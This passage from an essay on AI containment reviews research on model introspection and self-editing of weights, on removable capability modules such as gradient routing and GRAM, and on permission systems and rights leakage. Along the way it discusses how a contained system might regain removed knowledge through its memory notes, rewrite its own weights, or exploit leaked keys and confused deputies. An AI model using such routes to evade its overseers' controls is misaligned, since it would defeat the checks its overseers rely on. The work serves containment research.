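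The researchers suggest that a model simulates itself by beginning to work out its answer internally, then reading off the property it was asked about. That would explain why the models failed to predict properties of their long answers, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. The models were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user challenged it. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

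Self-simulation would be of limited use to a system looking for a part of itself to alter. Through it, the system can learn what it does now, but the challenge from self-knowledge requires it to predict what it would do after a change it has not yet made. Even in the test with changed behaviour, the model made its predictions after the researchers had altered it. Self-simulation also would not show which weights produce an answer.

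Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, doubt that the effect is introspection. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a model's guesses may match its own behaviour only because the same training shaped both. A fairer comparison is with a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point.

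Researchers tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature and measured which sentence it gave the higher probability, a direct measure of what it had learned about grammar. They also asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model.

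The answers correlated weakly with both, to about the same degree, and no correlation exceeded 0.25. After accounting for how similar two models were, Song and colleagues found no further benefit from asking a model about itself. An experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues did not. Before that training, Binder and colleagues' models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Models probably don't introspect in this way by default, but training can produce something that looks like introspection. It is hard to say how much of that is real access without comparing a model with a nearly identical one. Song and colleagues also allow that larger commercial models might do better than the open ones they tested.

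Models can sometimes describe tendencies that training has given them. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models then described their code as insecure. Song and colleagues, who recount the experiment, suspect that the models were drawing on associations in their original training text, where unsafe code and descriptions of it appear together. According to Zhang and colleagues, such models could also report their attitude to risk.

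Whichever explanation is right, these models know only that they have a tendency. People can know that they are short-tempered without knowing which nerve cells are responsible. If the planner in the materials laboratory could report that it favoured cheap experiments, it would know what to change but not which of its billions of weights produced the preference. It could still try to train the preference away, but it would not know what else the training had changed.

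### Can models detect what is happening inside them?

Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, looked for more direct access by planting an internal state and asking the model about it. The method works on activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers while it runs. (Weights stay fixed during use, while activations change with every word.)

For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it talked about that word and subtracted the average for other words, leaving a pattern that represented the word. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations, told the model that researchers might have injected a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

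Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials when the injection was made at the best strength and depth, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, none of Anthropic's released models reported detecting anything. Injecting the same concepts did not make a model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward answering yes does not explain the reports. The model also reported the injection before the concept had affected its text, which suggests that it did not infer the injection from its own words.

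When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

A success of this kind may also require less self-knowledge than it seems. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed nine sentences to OLMo 3 32B, an open model, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. The model answered correctly 89.6% of the time when they applied a strong disturbance in the first layer, but 37.7% of the time when they applied one of the same relative strength a few layers deeper.

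They also trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activations. Early in training, when the model could only guess, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time. It did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights. The disturbance evidently leaves an obvious trace, which a model can learn to report without any general view of its own computation. OLMo also located a sentence in its input, which is very different from locating one of its own parts.

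*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) estimates how much of its own activity a model can report. For every word in the model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the activation pattern that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. Only about 25 of these patterns are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the activity made up of these patterns, and found that it never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

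In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport and was about to answer "soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby" instead. They then split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which typically held 6–7% of the variation, and the part outside it. They scaled the two parts to equal strength. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the part outside it.

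Models with a different architecture give similar but weaker evidence. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), a strongly injected concept became the most likely next word in 49 of 101 trials on Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 on Nemotron. But the evaluators had already written the start of the answer, in which the model says it detects a thought. The counts therefore do not show that either model would have noticed an injection unaided.

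A model's reports from its workspace are largely about what it is working on, such as a sport, a sum, or a fruit it is supposed to keep in mind. Even perfect access to this workspace would not reveal which layer or matrix was performing the computation, and most of the model's processing would remain hidden from it.

One study that Zhang and colleagues review comes closer to testing what models know about their own design. In it, models could estimate their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. But they did so no more accurately than they estimated another model's, so they were probably inferring it from the text.

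Most of these experiments used models that stronger ones have since replaced. Lindsey found the best introspection in the most capable models available, so today's leading models may do better. Still, none of the experiments shows a model using introspection to work out which of its components does what.

### What can a model learn from papers and tools?

Progress on the outside route has been much faster. Language models learn from a lot of text about how language models work, including research in interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do. In autumn 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that GPT-6 Astra could apply some of this knowledge. They called the general approach weight-space programming, in which a language model reads or writes another network's weights directly, without training that network.

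In one experiment, Astra examined three language models and identified their copying heads, the components that copy earlier text. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Astra's list exactly matched the measured heads in all three models, each of which had 7.2 million parameters. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) points out that Astra used a published interpretability method that the researchers had never mentioned to it. A useful self-model requires this ability to match components to their jobs, but the three networks were tiny by the standards of current AI.

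Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, repeated several of the MIT experiments and tested their limits. Astra looked at the weights of networks that played simple video games and named the right game 12 times out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the weights, its answers fell to chance, so it had been using information in the weights. On three new games the researchers had designed, Astra worked out where things were on the board, which a simple heatmap also shows, but it mostly missed how the games worked, including which action did what.

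They also asked Astra to pick out language models that someone had tampered with. In 10 of 10 runs it identified a small model that had been poisoned during its original training, and in 7 of 10 it identified one poisoned afterwards. But it never found what triggered the malicious behaviour or described the behaviour itself. A system trying to change one of its own tendencies would need to know what its weights do, not just that something about them is odd.

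Networks that an AI has written are far easier to read than trained ones. Astra wrote one that plays Breakout, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Training makes nearly every weight nonzero and spreads the computation across them. Two models independently translated the Breakout network into ordinary program code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions that Goworek and colleagues tried. If engineers could build a whole AI from parts as plain as this network, the staff would understand it much better, and so would the AI.

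Size also limits how well an AI can read a network's weights. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding that Astra, working without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. A model with 27 billion parameters is nearly eight million times as large as the 3,457-weight network. For larger networks, an AI has to write code that measures the weights, and *Computation, not weight access* (2026) notes that the MIT edits to larger language models relied on code and repeated testing.

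Success at editing a model's weights is weak evidence of understanding them. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit that raises a test score may have come from search. In the best-known MIT example, an edit to 0.016% of a small model's weights raised its score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Goworek and colleagues relay a critic's finding that the edit stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly but did not make it better at mathematics.

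### Can a model study and change its own weights?

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues found no established evidence that deployed language models could access and control their own weights. By November, two research teams had given models that access.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They gave the model its own weights, its marked answers to practice maths problems, and a programming session in which it could inspect and edit the weights and run the edited version a limited number of times. They blocked ordinary training, so every change had to come from code the model wrote.

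In one task, the model had to repair a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues had overwritten eight rows of one matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with strong random noise, and the copy could no longer solve anything. They told the model only that some values were corrupt.

The model first edited the earliest layers, then dropped those edits when its tests went badly. It then compared the largest weight in each of the copy's output matrices with the typical weight in that matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in the layer-30 matrix and no more than about 162 in any other. The model capped the extreme values in that matrix and in 19 others. The copy's accuracy on new problems rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

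This is the clearest case so far of an AI finding a part of its own design that needed changing, but the AI misjudged which other parts were safe to alter. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the layer-30 matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%. The other 19 matrices had nothing wrong with them, and altering them as well lowered the copy's accuracy by 22 percentage points. The model's own tests did not reveal this because they compared the repaired copy with the damaged one, and the repaired copy was still much better.

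The fault was also conspicuous. Fan and colleagues chose noise strong enough to break the model, since weaker noise did not. A tendency that training has spread over many weights would not stand out this way.

The model had a harder time improving its undamaged weights. It found that about 80% of its answers hit the length limit, although 96% of the ones it finished were correct. It compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers and tried to remove the difference from a late layer, but this made its results worse. It then found a small edit to layer 8 that raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks.

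| Parameters | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit |
| 4 billion | Solved nothing in its own tests, then withdrew the edits | Accuracy stayed at 0% |
| 9 billion | Accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0% | Accuracy stayed at 0% |
| 27 billion | Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3% | Accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0% |

The 4-billion and 9-billion models added random noise to their weights, and when a test showed that this hurt, they guessed again.

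Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions with the largest model, in which their software checked each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions. Its best edit gained 6.6 points by raising one setting by the same amount in every layer of a certain type, so the improvement was real but did not depend on finding a particular component.

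In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let each edited model write the next edit. In every round, Qwen3.8-27B produced eight candidate edits to its own weights. A separate program scored them on 500 problems withheld from the model and accepted the best one only if it outscored the current version. After five rounds, accuracy on another 500 test problems had risen from 76.30% to 77.75%, a gain of about seven problems. The fifth round produced no improvement.

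The result depended heavily on an external check, a hidden test used to select among eight edits the model produced. If the model had known which edits would help, it would not have needed this selection. The researchers' instructions had also suggested a typical form of edit.

In both experiments, the models learned about themselves largely from the outside, by measuring their weights and activations with software as an engineer would. Other models have edited networks that were not their own in much the same way. Both teams judged edits by accuracy on problems, so the experiments tested whether an edited model still worked, but not whether it kept its goals.

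If a leading model of December 2026 ran the materials laboratory and could read its own code and manuals, it could probably draw up the six-part table itself. It would know much less about the planner's weights. With the right tools it might find a major fault in them, but it could not reliably tell which weights produced a given preference, or what else would change if it altered them.

That gap may not last. Goworek and colleagues gave the same weight-reading tasks to older models. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly guessed, and gave the same answer for 19 of 20 game networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 networks right. By September, Astra could both read game-playing networks and write strong ones. Goworek and colleagues suspect that these abilities were an unintended result of training models to write software. If so, AI systems will probably keep getting better at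 understanding their own weights even if no developer aims for it, and designers should not count a system's ignorance of itself as a layer of containment.

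## Can an AI be divided into modules with gated capabilities?

If an AI may come to understand its own design, the boundaries in that design must hold even when it does. Designers can put boundaries between separate programs that communicate through ordinary software, or they can try to divide a single neural network internally. The six parts in the laboratory's table look like separate programs, but whether they are depends on what each part is made of.

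### Superintelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) makes the fullest case for building advanced AI out of separate programs, a model he calls comprehensive AI services. A service is a task, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft, that a system performs for a person or another program. Large services call on narrower ones, as modules do in existing software. Together the services could do everything people want from a superintelligence, though no single system would do it all.

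General intelligence seems to require learning new things, but Drexler argued that a system can do this without changing itself, because one of its services could be building new services. The builder can stay the same while it builds a system that has the new ability. For example, a program that writes a chess program does not become any better at chess.

Drexler also expected this arrangement to work better than self-modification. Developers can pool data from many running copies of a system, train an improved version centrally, test it and then release it. An AI can use its abilities without learning anything, which people cannot easily do, so developers can freeze a service once it is in use.

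In the materials laboratory, the staff could bar the planner from changing anything and still get better planners from a separate development service. The danger would then move to that service, so a gate on the release of new services would have to provide the protection that gates on self-modification provide in the original proposal.

Drexler accepted that people could combine services into a system that behaves like a single agent, and that such behaviour might also emerge unintentionally. The model is partly a description of how developers already work and partly advice to keep working that way. As a safety measure, it depends on developers following that advice, which nothing in the technology forces them to do.

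### Does a module have only the abilities it needs?

Boundaries between modules do little to limit an AI if one of the modules can do everything. Stuart Armstrong's post *Intelligence modules* discusses this problem and develops an earlier suggestion of Drexler's. Designers would split an AI into modules with one role each, such as motivation, estimating probabilities, modelling the world or understanding language. Armstrong worried mainly that a module might contain more than its role requires. A language module could be a general intelligence motivated to understand language, and it would pass any ordinary language test.

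Armstrong listed possible ways to detect or prevent this, including:

- The module should be as short as its job allows, since extra abilities usually take extra code.
- It should still work when designers add noise to its data or slightly alter the modules around it. A module that fails may fit only one particular AI.
- Its performance should fall if the world were substantially different, but not if the same information arrived in a different form.
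- Its program should need many changes before it gains some other ability. A general intelligence would fail this test, because changing its motivation is enough to give it a new job.
- An AI with the opposite motivation, allowed to flip a limited number of the module's bits, should not be able to use it as a starting point for its own purposes.

Armstrong presented these tests as the beginning of a definition and had not tried them out. The length test is weak because no procedure can find the shortest program for every task, and the shortest program for a job as broad as understanding language might well be a general reasoner. The test that counts changes is more practical because researchers can apply something like it to a neural network. They retrain the network on an ability it is supposed to lack and measure how much training it needs.

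### What developers built instead

The leading companies each trained a few very large general models instead of building many narrow services, and the same model can translate, write software and plan experiments. Running a million copies of it does not make the system modular, because the copies have the same weights and mostly the same dispositions. Drexler's picture was partly right, since a general model that answers one request and then stops is still more like a very broad service than an agent with long-term plans.

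The agent systems of 2025 and 2026 have brought some modularity back. Many of their scaffolds make separate calls to a model for planning, doing the work and checking it. Ordinary software can enforce boundaries between these parts and set graded permissions for them.

However, several of the parts may be the same model. Suppose the laboratory's planner, world model and evaluator are one language model with three sets of instructions. Software can still stop the planner from writing to the evaluator. But the planner has all of the evaluator's abilities, and new instructions alone would turn it into the evaluator, so it fails Armstrong's test. A flaw in the shared weights would also affect all three parts, causing a common-cause failure. To limit the planner's abilities as well as its permissions, designers would have to use separately trained models or divide the model itself.

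### Why abilities spread through a network

Nobody assigns particular weights to particular tasks in an ordinary neural network. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the error to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. Training uses these values, called gradients, to adjust the weights. Almost any example can change almost any weight, and the only criterion is whether the output improves, so weights that help with one task end up helping with others.

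In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into a short code and reconstruct them. When they trained it on only five of the ten digits, the code also worked well for the other five. Presumably the network had learned about lines and curves, which all digits share.

Cloud and colleagues describe abilities that depend on each other in this way as entangled. For instance, much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Finding all the weights behind an ability is also hard once training is over. Researchers who cut out the parts of a network that seemed responsible for a concept found that the network could quickly learn it again.

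### How gradient routing confines an ability

Cloud and colleagues therefore choose where an ability will go before training starts. Their method, gradient routing, controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. Let v be a point in the network and let u stand for each of the points it feeds into. Write G(v) for the gradient at v. Gradient routing calculates it as

G(v) = Σ α(v,u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v,

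where the sum runs over every u, and ∂u/∂v is the effect on u of a small change in v. The trainers choose the numbers α, which can differ from one example to the next. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If an α is 0, no learning signal passes along that connection. The rule applies only to learning, so the whole network can still contribute to each prediction.

To remove an ability from a language model, they used three steps:

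1. They added new neurons to some of the layers.
2. They trained the whole model from scratch. On selected words in the texts they wanted the model to forget, they reduced or even reversed learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the new neurons did most of the learning.
3. They deleted the new neurons and trained the model briefly on other text to repair the damage.

A simpler method is filtering, which leaves the unwanted texts out of the training data. Using a 28-million-parameter model and a set of children's stories, researchers tried to remove the model's ability to predict stories about forests and trees. Filtering held up best against retraining when every such story was labelled, but gradient routing worked better than filtering when some labels were missing.

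Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories creates useful features in the new neurons. The model then uses those features on unlabelled stories about the same subject, so it makes smaller errors on them and the original neurons have less to learn. In a 303-million-parameter model, they routed only the word "California" to one chosen position in the activations, but "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" became associated with that position too.

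However, the early method did considerable damage. In a 700-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general text. They then repaired the model with general text and retrained it on just two of the biology texts, which reduced the increases to 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on general text. The lasting damage was greater on biology, but most of the original effect was gone.

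### Modules that designers can remove or switch on

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced the damage by preparing the model for the deletion during training. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology: one of 32 attention heads, which pass information between words, and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. All the weights learned from the remaining articles.

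When the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model lost more of its knowledge of biology than it would have lost through filtering at the same level of general performance. Its loss of other knowledge was equivalent to training it with about 5% less computation.

Little of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the other weights. In a smaller test, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million parameters. The model was trained on 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of unlabelled Spanish, but after the deletion its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The leakage shrank as the researchers enlarged the model from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

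In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used a method they call GRAM to build a model with modules that its operators can switch on or off separately. Each layer has a large core, which is always active, and a small module for each special subject. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time. When the model trains on general text, the researchers sometimes switch on a module at random, so that the core works well with or without it.

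Each score is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model, trained on everything, had completed when it performed equally well. A model that scores 1 performs as well as the finished ordinary model, and one that scores 0.5 performs as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. The scores below come from models with about 26 million parameters, trained on children's stories with four special topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method, meant to suppress an ability after ordinary training.

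| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM did about as well as filtering, but it needed one training run where filtering needed five. Both methods still scored high on a removed topic, 0.77 for GRAM and 0.78 for filtering, although the filtered models had never seen a story on the topic. A model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens by training on stories about other things.

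Better isolation also lowers general performance. When the core never learned from the special topics, it scored 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on the removed topics. When it always learned from them, it scored 0.97 and 0.89. Designers can choose a point in between, but they cannot have both the full benefit of shared learning and the best isolation.

Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering did and had little effect on general performance. In a model half that size, with half the labels missing, the removed subjects scored 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering. Operators can include or leave out each of the four modules, which gives 16 versions of one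 model.

A module can be partly on, which allows a form of graded access to an ability. As researchers turned one module up from zero to full strength, performance on its subject returned to the ordinary model's level, while general performance stayed the same. But a module that is only switched off is still stored with the model, so the protection depends on who controls the switch. Deleting the module is safer, though the staff then lose the ability too.

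The same approach can confine a tendency, such as cheating. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks that also rewarded cheating. They added two parts to each model, one to keep and one to discard. An automatic monitor flagged some of the cheating, and only the part to be discarded learned from the flagged attempts. In the main test, the model had 8 billion parameters and the monitor recognised one of three ways to cheat. Before the second part was deleted, the model cheated in that way in up to 38% of its attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated at all, even in the two ways the monitor could not recognise, and the share of problems it solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

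These results make it plausible that designers could put some of the laboratory planner's specialised knowledge, and perhaps some of its bad habits, into parts they can remove. But the largest model in the GRAM experiments had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers judged it by how well it predicted text. They do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns such a model into a useful assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models and may never do so.

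### How quickly does a removed ability return?

Retraining shows whether an ability is gone or only hidden. Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models until each knew as much biology as a model that had never lost any. A model that had gone through ordinary unlearning took 50 steps and 13 million tokens of biology. The model with its reserved weights deleted took 350 steps and 92 million tokens, as did a model trained without any biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. The original training set held roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning the subject took about two-thirds as much text as the original set contained.

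Other methods make relearning harder still. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of a model's training data and periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering out individual medical tokens left the largest models as weak at medicine as if they had been trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about a thirtieth for filtering out whole documents. The models became slightly worse at biology, but not at subjects further from medicine.

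This makes removal a useful layer against someone with limited data and computing power. It is weaker against a superintelligence with plenty of both, which might find tens of millions of tokens a small obstacle. Whether it could retrain itself would depend on its permissions.

### Could a general reasoner rebuild what is missing?

A capable system may not need retraining to regain the missing knowledge, because it could work it out or read it while doing a task. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model without its biology weights could still use biological information that someone gives it.

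Language models trained only on old text give some evidence. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text written before 1931, along with a modern twin of the same design. *Introducing talkie* describes a test of old-text models and their modern twins on programming in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. The prompt included sample functions, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. In one successful answer, an old-text model was given a function that shifts every letter of a message five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the function that shifts them back.

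The model had therefore done something useful in a field that did not exist when its training texts were written. But its solution was little more than the function it was given with a plus sign changed to a minus. This shows that a model can extend an example in an unfamiliar field, which is much easier than rebuilding the field. A superintelligence would presumably get much further.

As Roland and colleagues increased their models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the subjects whose modules were switched off. This is encouraging for containment, but they also found that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. If that continues, a superintelligence with a module missing could be far worse at that module's subject than its complete version and still know enough to be dangerous.

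In the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' announcement of GRAM, someone asked whether it would remain useful once models could learn continually and work out what they lacked. The reply was that it would, because a developer could monitor the information a model takes in, and because working something out again takes computation. Both points are reasonable, but they show only that removing an ability can slow a system down and expose what it is doing, not that removal makes the ability unavailable.

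How long removing knowledge delays the system depends on what is removed. Suppose the laboratory's staff remove its knowledge of highly toxic compounds but leave it general chemistry. The system could deduce some of what it had lost. Other facts depend on measurements, so it would have to find them in documents or run experiments, which would need the gatekeeper's approval. Since the system can write freely to memory, it could keep whatever it learned there. Over months, it might regain the ability through its notes, without any change to its weights.

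General reasoning is much harder to gate than chemistry, because every module relies on it. In GRAM it belongs to the core, which is always on. The ability to understand one's own design may also be hard to gate. If it is a by-product of learning to write software, as Goworek and colleagues suspected, designers could not remove it without making the system a worse programmer. They can keep particular knowledge from a superintelligence for a while, but probably not the general ability it would use to study itself.

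## What do graded permissions guarantee?

Designers may be unable to remove a superintelligence's general reasoning, but they can still deny it permission to act on a particular module. Permission depends on what the surrounding machine will carry out, not on what the system can work out. Computer scientists have studied how to grade permissions since the 1960s and have proved a good deal about what a set of permissions can and cannot guarantee.

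### Rings and least privilege

The Multics operating system of the 1960s sorted programs into numbered protection rings, with the most trusted in ring 0. A program could use anything in its own ring or further out, but could reach inwards only through fixed entry points called gates. Most computers today use two levels. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in the inner one and ordinary programs run in the outer one.

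In the materials laboratory, the staff might put the gatekeeper in ring 0, the evaluator and tool interface in ring 1, the planner and world model in ring 2, and memory in ring 3. However, rings rank all components on a single scale of privilege. The tool interface belongs near the centre because it operates the furnaces, but from ring 1 it could also rewrite the planner and the evaluator, which its job doesn't require.

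Security engineers prefer the principle of least privilege. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as the rule that every entity should work with the smallest set of privileges its task requires, and points out that this means giving rights to small entities as well as limiting the rights themselves. Many operating systems instead give rights to whole user accounts, so every program a person runs can do whatever that person can do.

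The laboratory's original table has the same fault, since it gives one set of rights to the system as a whole. The staff could give each module its own rights instead:

| Module | Measurements | Notes and plans | World model | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Read | Read and write | Ask for predictions | Ask for scores |
| World model | Read | None | Runs itself | None |
| Evaluator | None | None | Ask for predictions | Runs itself |
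| Tool interface | Add | None | None | None |

A table of this kind is an access matrix. Under this one, no module could have replaced the laboratory's measurements with their averages, because the tool interface may only add measurements and no module may change or delete them. The system therefore can't correct a faulty reading either. The planner can only write a note about it, which the staff may or may not act on.

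### The gatekeeper as a reference monitor

Something has to enforce the matrix. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson called this component a reference monitor and set three requirements for it:

- It checks every access.
- The programs it controls cannot tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The laboratory's gatekeeper is meant to be such a monitor. The system has no access to the gatekeeper, so it cannot tamper with it, provided the gatekeeper runs on something the system cannot change. Checking every access is harder, because the original design lets the system write to memory without permission. The staff would have to put a small check on memory too, even if it only kept measurements separate from notes.

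Keeping the gatekeeper small is hardest, because it also has to judge whether a rewritten planner is acceptable, and no short program can do that well. Access control usually handles this by separating the decision from its enforcement. The staff review each change with whatever tools they like and sign the exact text of any change they approve. A small enforcer then checks the signature and installs that text. People can analyse the enforcer completely and show that it never installs an unsigned change, but this doesn't show that the staff were right to sign.

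### Object capabilities

An access matrix shows who holds which rights at one moment. Miller and colleagues argue that it omits the most important thing about a security system, how those rights can change. Two systems with identical matrices may have different rules for passing rights on, and so may give very different protection.

They favour object capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder the authority to use it. A program without a capability for the furnace cannot even address a command to it. In an ordinary system, by contrast, any program can name a file, and the operating system then checks whether the program has permission to use it.

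Capabilities spread only along existing links. To give Bob access to Carol, Alice must already hold capabilities to both. No transfer can connect two parties that had no path between them. To check that a group of programs cannot gain access to anything outside it, an engineer only has to confirm that no path leads out of the group.

Access can also be revoked. Alice can give Bob a capability to a go-between that forwards his messages to Carol, and keep the power to switch the go-between off. If Bob passes his access on to Ted, switching off the go-between cuts off Ted as well. In the laboratory, the staff could put a go-between in front of each furnace and stop all use of that furnace at once, without finding out which modules had access.

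Capabilities also help with the confused deputy problem, in which a program acts for two parties and has no way to distinguish their authority. In the original example, a compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to store its output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the bills. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a reference to the output file, and the user had no reference to the billing file. The laboratory's tool interface is also a deputy, since it acts for both the planner and the staff.

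Some researchers doubted that capabilities could confine anything. In 1984 Boebert argued that a program with secret information could pick up a capability that a less trusted program had left in shared storage and use it to pass the secrets to that program. Miller and colleagues reply that this works only if programs can store capabilities as ordinary data, and most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data.

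The distinction matters a great deal for an AI with an open memory. Many current services grant access to anyone who presents the right password or key, which is just a string of characters. If the laboratory's permissions worked that way, the planner could write them in its notes, and anyone who read the notes could use them. If the kernel keeps capabilities separate from the notes, the planner can write down everything it knows about the furnace without letting readers operate it.

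Sharing too little is also a failure. A planner that could reach nothing would be safe but useless to the staff. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* holds that an access control system has to spread the rights programs need to cooperate while limiting the spread of rights that would create vulnerabilities.

### Can a right reach the wrong party?

Staff who set the permissions will want to know whether a module that lacks a right today could ever acquire it. Suppose they add two sensible rules to the laboratory: a program that maintains a module may change that module, and any program may share its rights with helpers it creates. Together, these rules may let a helper that no one on the staff has considered change the world model. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that simple protection rules can "interact in extremely complex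 ways" and that informal arguments tend to overlook this.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, made the question precise. In their model, P[s, o] is the set of rights that party s holds over object o. A system has a fixed list of commands, each with conditions and a series of simple operations. One command might be:

if *own* is in P[owner, file], then enter *read* into P[friend, file].

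The other operations delete a right, or create or destroy a party or an object. A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a matrix cell that did not already contain it. A starting arrangement is safe for that right if no sequence of commands, however long, can leak it.

Many leaks are harmless because owners often intend to share access. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted parties from the matrix before asking whether a right can leak. The laboratory's staff would remove themselves and the gatekeeper, then ask whether the remaining modules could obtain the right to change the evaluator. An answer of no would hold only while the staff deserved that trust.

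#### Why there is no general answer

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer the safety question for every set of rules. Their proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a party in the matrix, and each party owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that that cell's party holds over itself. The party for the cell being read also holds a right over itself that represents the machine's current state.

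Every move of the machine then corresponds to a command that swaps a few rights. When the machine reaches its final state, a new right appears that was never in the matrix before. That right therefore leaks exactly when the computation finishes, and Turing had shown that no procedure can always predict whether a computation will finish. Even with a single fixed set of rules, it can be impossible to determine in general whether a right will leak if the starting matrix may vary.

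A real computer can hold only a limited number of objects, so the question is answerable in principle. But Harrison and colleagues showed that even when no new objects can be created, the question belongs to a class of problems that probably take exponential time to solve.

They also found a kind of system that is easy to check, in which each command performs only one operation. If such a system has g kinds of right, S parties and O objects to begin with, the shortest route to a leak takes at most

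g(S + 1)(O + 1) + 1

commands before the one that leaks. For the laboratory's six modules, counted as both parties and objects, and four levels of permission, that comes to 4 × 7 × 7 + 1 = 197. Unfortunately hardly any real system is this simple. Just creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations in one command.

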